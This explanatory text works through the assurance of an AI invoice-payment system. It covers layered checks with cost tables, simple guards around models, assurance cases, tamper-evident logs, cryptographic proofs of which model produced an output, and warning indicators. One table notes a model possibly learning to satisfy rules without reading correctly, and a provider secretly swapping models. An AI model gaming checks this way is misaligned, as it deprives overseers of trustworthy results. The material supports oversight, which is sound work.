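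If a payment has to pass two checks, their order affects the cost but not which payments get through. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ per payment and reject shares r₁ and r₂ of all payments, running the first check first costs c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ per payment. This is less than the reverse order costs if c₁/r₁ is less than c₂/r₂. The ratio is about 0.4 cents for a set of rules that costs a hundredth of a cent and rejects 2.6% of payments, and $50 for a clerk who costs $1 and rejects 2%, so running the rules first costs less.

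The order of the checks matters for safety if one check influences the next, for example if a clerk sees the model's version of a large payment before entering it. Which checks to use also depends on the payment. If an invoice gives a new bank account, a clerk should call the supplier whatever the other checks find, because the company may be unable to recover the money. If a clerk has to check a payment anyway, a second model may add little. Caps come last in the sequence, but the company should set them before it releases its first payment, when it has not yet measured anything else.

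### The invoice example from start to finish

On a typical day, 200 of the company's 10,000 payments are wrong. Suppose its rules catch 80% of these, which leaves 40, and also reject 1% of the correct payments. A second model then reads each invoice. It catches 90% of the errors it doesn't make itself, and rejects 2% of the correct payments that reach it. If both models make the same mistake on half of the 40, the second model misses all 20 of those and 2 of the others, so 22 wrong payments remain. If its errors were independent of the first model's, about 4 would remain.

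About one in 433 of the payments that pass both checks is wrong. A review costs $1 and an error costs $400, so having clerks review a random selection of these payments would cost slightly more than it saved. A confidence threshold therefore has to find errors at a higher rate than random selection does. Suppose the 500 payments with the lowest confidence scores include 6 of the 22 errors.

| Step | Correct payments left | Wrong payments left | Sent to clerks |
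|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 9,800 | 200 | 0 |
| Rules | 9,702 | 40 | 258 |
| Second model | 9,508 | 22 | 212 |
| Confidence threshold | 9,014 | 16 | 500 |

The clerks receive 970 payments and take about 32 hours to check them, which is one working day for four clerks. Of these, 786 are correct and 184 are wrong. If the clerks approve 5% of the wrong ones, another 9 errors get through, for a total of 25.

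The company also caps automatic payments at $5,000. Clerks separately enter the 300 larger payments each day, which takes another ten hours. This catches few errors, but they are the most expensive ones, so suppose it cuts the average cost of an error from $400 to $150. Finally, the company holds every payment for a day and sends each supplier a notice of the amount and the account. If the replies expose 10 of the 25 errors, 15 wrong payments go out. The table adds the measures one at a time and leaves out the cost of running the models.

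| Measures in place | Wrong payments a day | Expected loss a year | Clerks a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Rules, second model and review | 31 | $3.1 million | $0.12 million | $3.2 million |
| Threshold added | 25 | $2.5 million | $0.24 million | $2.7 million |
| Cap added | 25 | $0.94 million | $0.32 million | $1.3 million |
| Holding period added | 15 | $0.56 million | $0.32 million | $0.88 million |

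Each new measure changes the value of the others. The threshold prevents six errors a day, which would have cost $2,400 in total, for $500 of clerks' time. Once the cap and the holding period are in place, those six errors would cost only about $540, so the threshold barely pays for itself.

The expected loss is still well above the $100,000 a year the managers would accept. At $150 per error, that limit allows one wrong payment in 3,750, or 2.7 a day. More votes from the same models won't reduce the loss enough, because most of the remaining errors are ones that both models make or that clerks approve. The company could ask the suppliers with the worst scans for electronic invoices, and have a second clerk review the rejected payments.

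All of these figures depend on assumptions the company has to test, most importantly how many errors the two models share. If clerks audit 1,300 randomly chosen payments that passed both models and find no errors, the company can rule out 22 or more errors a day with 95% confidence. This takes 11 days at 120 audits a day. If the true number is 4 a day, the clerks have a 58% chance of finding none in the audit.

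Confirming the final result takes longer. If the true number of wrong payments is 15 in 10,000, the company would have to audit about 20,000 payments to have about an even chance of showing that the number is below 20. The sample must include payments that clerks approved, since those contain more than a third of the errors. If the company later improves the system and wants to claim one error in 3,750 payments, it will need to audit 11,250 payments without finding an error.

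### Why simple checks deserve more trust than the model

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to AI safety. One is to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training and testing. The other, which they prefer, is to assume that the AI will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that check its behaviour and step in when necessary. For example, an AI system can fly an unmanned aircraft while a conventional navigation system keeps it within a permitted area. The guard's designers don't need to know how the AI decides where to fly.

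Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards because engineers can study how a simple component works instead of relying on tests alone. They say that if engineers who have studied a program are 95% confident it has no faults, and it runs for n hours without failing, it will probably run for another 10n hours without failing. With testing alone, they give it only an even chance of lasting another n hours. A programmer can gain this confidence in a 20-line rule by reading it, but nobody can gain it by reading a model's billions of weights.

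A guard is much less useful if it gets its information from the model it is guarding. A self-driving car's safety software can't prevent a collision with a pedestrian whom the car's AI has failed to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same objection to safeguards built into a language model. In the invoice system, a rule that uses the model's reading of the supplier's name will look up the wrong file if the model misread the name. The cap doesn't have this weakness if the bank enforces it on the actual payment.

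Different AI systems can still help as a middle layer. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a much higher standard. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, but the safety case doesn't depend on it. The invoice company can use its second model in a similar way to the limitation system. Like Butler and Finelli, Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove that different systems fail independently, though engineers can gather modest evidence that they do.

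The way a system combines its components can also cause failures. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its cameras, radar and laser scanner had detected her several seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path. If the invoice company's models disagree about a total, its program should therefore pass the payment to a clerk instead of picking an answer by a fixed priority.

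Models have become much more accurate since June 2025, when Bloomfield and Rushby last revised their report. They expected minor failures to become rarer but saw little reason to expect the same of serious ones. They cite an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which one system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second, so fixing the faults they have seen will hardly improve the second system. Higher benchmark scores don't show which of the two systems a model resembles.

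### Writing the assurance case

An assurance case starts with a main claim, such as that the payment system is acceptable, breaks it into smaller claims and supports those with evidence. Part of the invoice company's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic payment exceeds $5,000 | The bank enforces the limit, and the company has tested it | The system could split a large payment into several small ones |
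| Every payment goes to the account in the supplier's file | A program looks up the account, and the model can't edit the file | A fraudster could persuade a clerk to change the file |
| Fewer than 20 payments in 10,000 are wrong | An audit of 20,000 random payments found 29 errors | The auditors may have missed some errors, or the model may have changed since |

Bloomfield and Rushby say that such a case should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change its conclusion. Reviewers therefore look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. A daily limit for each supplier resolves the doubt about split payments. The doubt about the auditors requires a change to the claim, because if they miss one error in five, the audit supports a limit no lower than 25 in 10,000. The case must record any remaining doubt and show that the risk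 is negligible.

They also want the argument to be deductive, so that the main claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Koopman objects that this is impossible for complex systems such as self-driving cars, because nobody can fully predict the world they operate in. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the argument can still be deductive if it states which parts are uncertain, so that engineers can monitor those parts or accept the risk. The invoice company would then have to write down, for example, that its error rate assumes the present mix of suppliers, although even a valid argument can't show that the mix will stay the same.

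*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt, with the reasons for it, the underlying assumptions and its possible impact. This is most useful when reviewers dismiss a doubt. Suppose the company dismisses the risk from new invoice layouts because new suppliers send less than 1% of its invoices. If it later buys a competitor and takes on 500 suppliers, reviewers can see from the form that they need to reconsider the decision.

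### What to record for each output

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that logs can be as critical as safety functions, because investigators need them after a failure. They cite Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose failures were difficult to demonstrate conclusively and led to miscarriages of justice. For each payment, the invoice company should record:

- the exact versions of the model, the prompt and the checking programs, and the model's settings;
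- the scan and every other input, such as the purchase order as it stood that day;
- the model's full output, including any tries that failed a check;
- the result of each check, with the confidence score and the threshold in force;
- who reviewed the payment, how long they took and what they changed;
- when the payment became final, and any later correction.

The company has to store the output itself because running the same request again may give a different answer. If an auditor later finds that a new version of the model misreads one supplier's layout, the records show which other payments that version prepared for that supplier.

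The AI system must not be able to edit these records. The company can also make tampering visible with cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. If each record contains the fingerprint of the one before, as in Bitcoin, a changed record will no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next one. The company should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere, so that nobody can recalculate all the fingerprints without being noticed.

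### Proving which model produced an output

The model version in these records is usually just what the provider reported. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the text, and that users can't reliably tell from the output. In *FlashProve-Next*, the independent researcher Song (2026) observes that a receipt signed by the provider doesn't solve this, because the provider is the one whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

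In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic proofs of a reply's origin. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's exact weights without revealing them. For each request, the prover shows that a model with these weights produced the reply. Many such systems rely on random challenges, as Freivalds' test does. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common technique called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds with a random challenge in each, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

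*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the system's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. One H100, a data-centre graphics processor, proves about 110 tokens a second, which takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. This is still much faster than an earlier system, which would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, according to an estimate cited in *DiFR* (2025).

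If each invoice took 1,024 tokens, one H100 would need about 26 hours to prove a day's 10,000 invoices. The proofs would take up 188 GB, and checking them one after another would take 47 hours. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 1,024 tokens as the limit for a request, so longer invoices wouldn't work. FlashProve also has a trusted base. According to Pogorelec, its developers don't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

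Secure hardware slows the model down much less. The chip isolates the model from the rest of the computer and signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a slowdown of 1–3% when engineers configured the system well and 30–40% when they didn't. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, and they didn't measure security. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes a trend toward low-cost designs that give up resistance to physical attacks.

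| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's signed receipt | Almost none | The provider can lie |
| Secure hardware | 1–3% slower if well configured | Users have to trust the chip maker |
| Full cryptographic proof (FlashProve) | 72–94 times the normal processor time | Cost, and a limit of 1,024 tokens |

Other methods are faster but give somewhat less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that records a model's computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while an earlier system took 388 seconds to prove it. The faster method gives up some of the usual cryptographic assumptions. For models with public weights, the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems offers CommitLLM, in which the provider commits to its computation and customers can audit it later.

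Song's system checks random samples of the computation. It reliably catches a provider that uses a cheaper model for a whole reply, but with the default settings, a provider could replace almost half of the words in every reply without failing the check. Changing one digit of a payment total could therefore go unnoticed. The system also doesn't cover whether the information that the model gets from outside tools is true.

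All these methods certify where an output came from, not whether it is correct. Project Vail's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* makes the same distinction between verifiability and accuracy. If the model reads $748 as $784, a valid proof shows that the approved model made the mistake. Such proofs are still useful in the assurance case because they support the claim that the company is using the model whose error rate it measured.

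### Signs that the system is failing

Audits reveal gradual changes slowly, so the company also needs earlier warnings. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which track smaller claims that support the main one. A self-driving car might have to stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the assurance case is probably wrong. The invoice company can similarly compare one supplier or one clerk with the rest. Many warning signs look like good news at first:

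| Sign | Harmless explanation | Dangerous explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules reject fewer payments | The model has improved | A rule has stopped running, or the model has learned to satisfy the rules without reading correctly | Submit test payments that break each rule, and audit payments that pass |
| The two models agree more often after an update | Both make fewer errors | They make more of the same errors | Run both on labelled invoices and count the shared errors |
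| A clerk approves everything | The payments are all correct | The clerk has stopped reading them | Plant wrong payments among the real ones |
| More payments clear the confidence threshold | The scans are clearer | The new model is more confident even when it is wrong | Recalibrate with new labelled examples |

The company should decide in advance what change will trigger an investigation. Its rules normally reject 258 payments a day. If rejections are independent, the standard deviation is about 16, so the number should fall below 210 by chance only about once in three years. If it does fall below 210, a program could stop releasing payments until someone has checked the rules. The company could also stop payments from the previous day that are still in the holding period.

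Individual errors can be warnings too. Airlines must report every incident, and investigators look into even minor ones because a small failure may have the same cause as a future disaster. When an audit finds a payment of $784 that should have been $748, the cause matters more than the $36. If a new version of the model caused the error, the same mistake may have affected much larger payments, and the company can use its records to find them.
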